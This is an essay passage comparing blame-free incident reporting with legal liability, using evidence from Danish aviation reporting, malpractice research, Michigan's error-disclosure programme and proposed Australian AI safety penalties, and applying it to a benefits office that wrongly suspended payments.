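This is the main argument for reviews without blame, in which investigators ask how the error became possible and don't punish the person who reports it. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported an incident promptly. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an aviation safety group, says controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.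 Part of that rise came from reports of minor events. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, which are easier to compare, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The authorities had previously been missing most of the incidents they needed to study, though the increase in reports doesn't prove that flying became safer.

The case for personal liability is that people take more care when they could lose money, a job or their freedom. Blame-free review also does little when officials know about a fault and choose to continue, as they did with Robodebt. Evidence from medicine gives the deterrence argument limited support. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. But insurance pays most malpractice awards, so those studies can't show whether a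 fine or prison sentence would change an executive's behaviour.

An organisation can be open about its errors and still compensate the people they harm. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering to pay for those that were the hospitals' fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the study, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Still, the hospitals admitted their mistakes without the flood of claims that lawyers often warn about.

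The two approaches conflict less if they apply to different conduct. Denmark's protection excluded gross negligence and sabotage, and controllers could be punished for not reporting. Australia may end up with a similar mix. Companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, while officials consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious harm, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The details matter because a company that fears prosecution for the incident itself will want its lawyers to read every report first.

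The benefits office could promise not to discipline a reviewer who reports her own mistake within a few days, unless she acted deliberately or recklessly. The promise wouldn't cover a manager who hides a report or ignores a known fault. It also wouldn't reduce what the office owes the 68 people whose benefits it wrongly suspended, since they need the money whether or not anyone was to blame.
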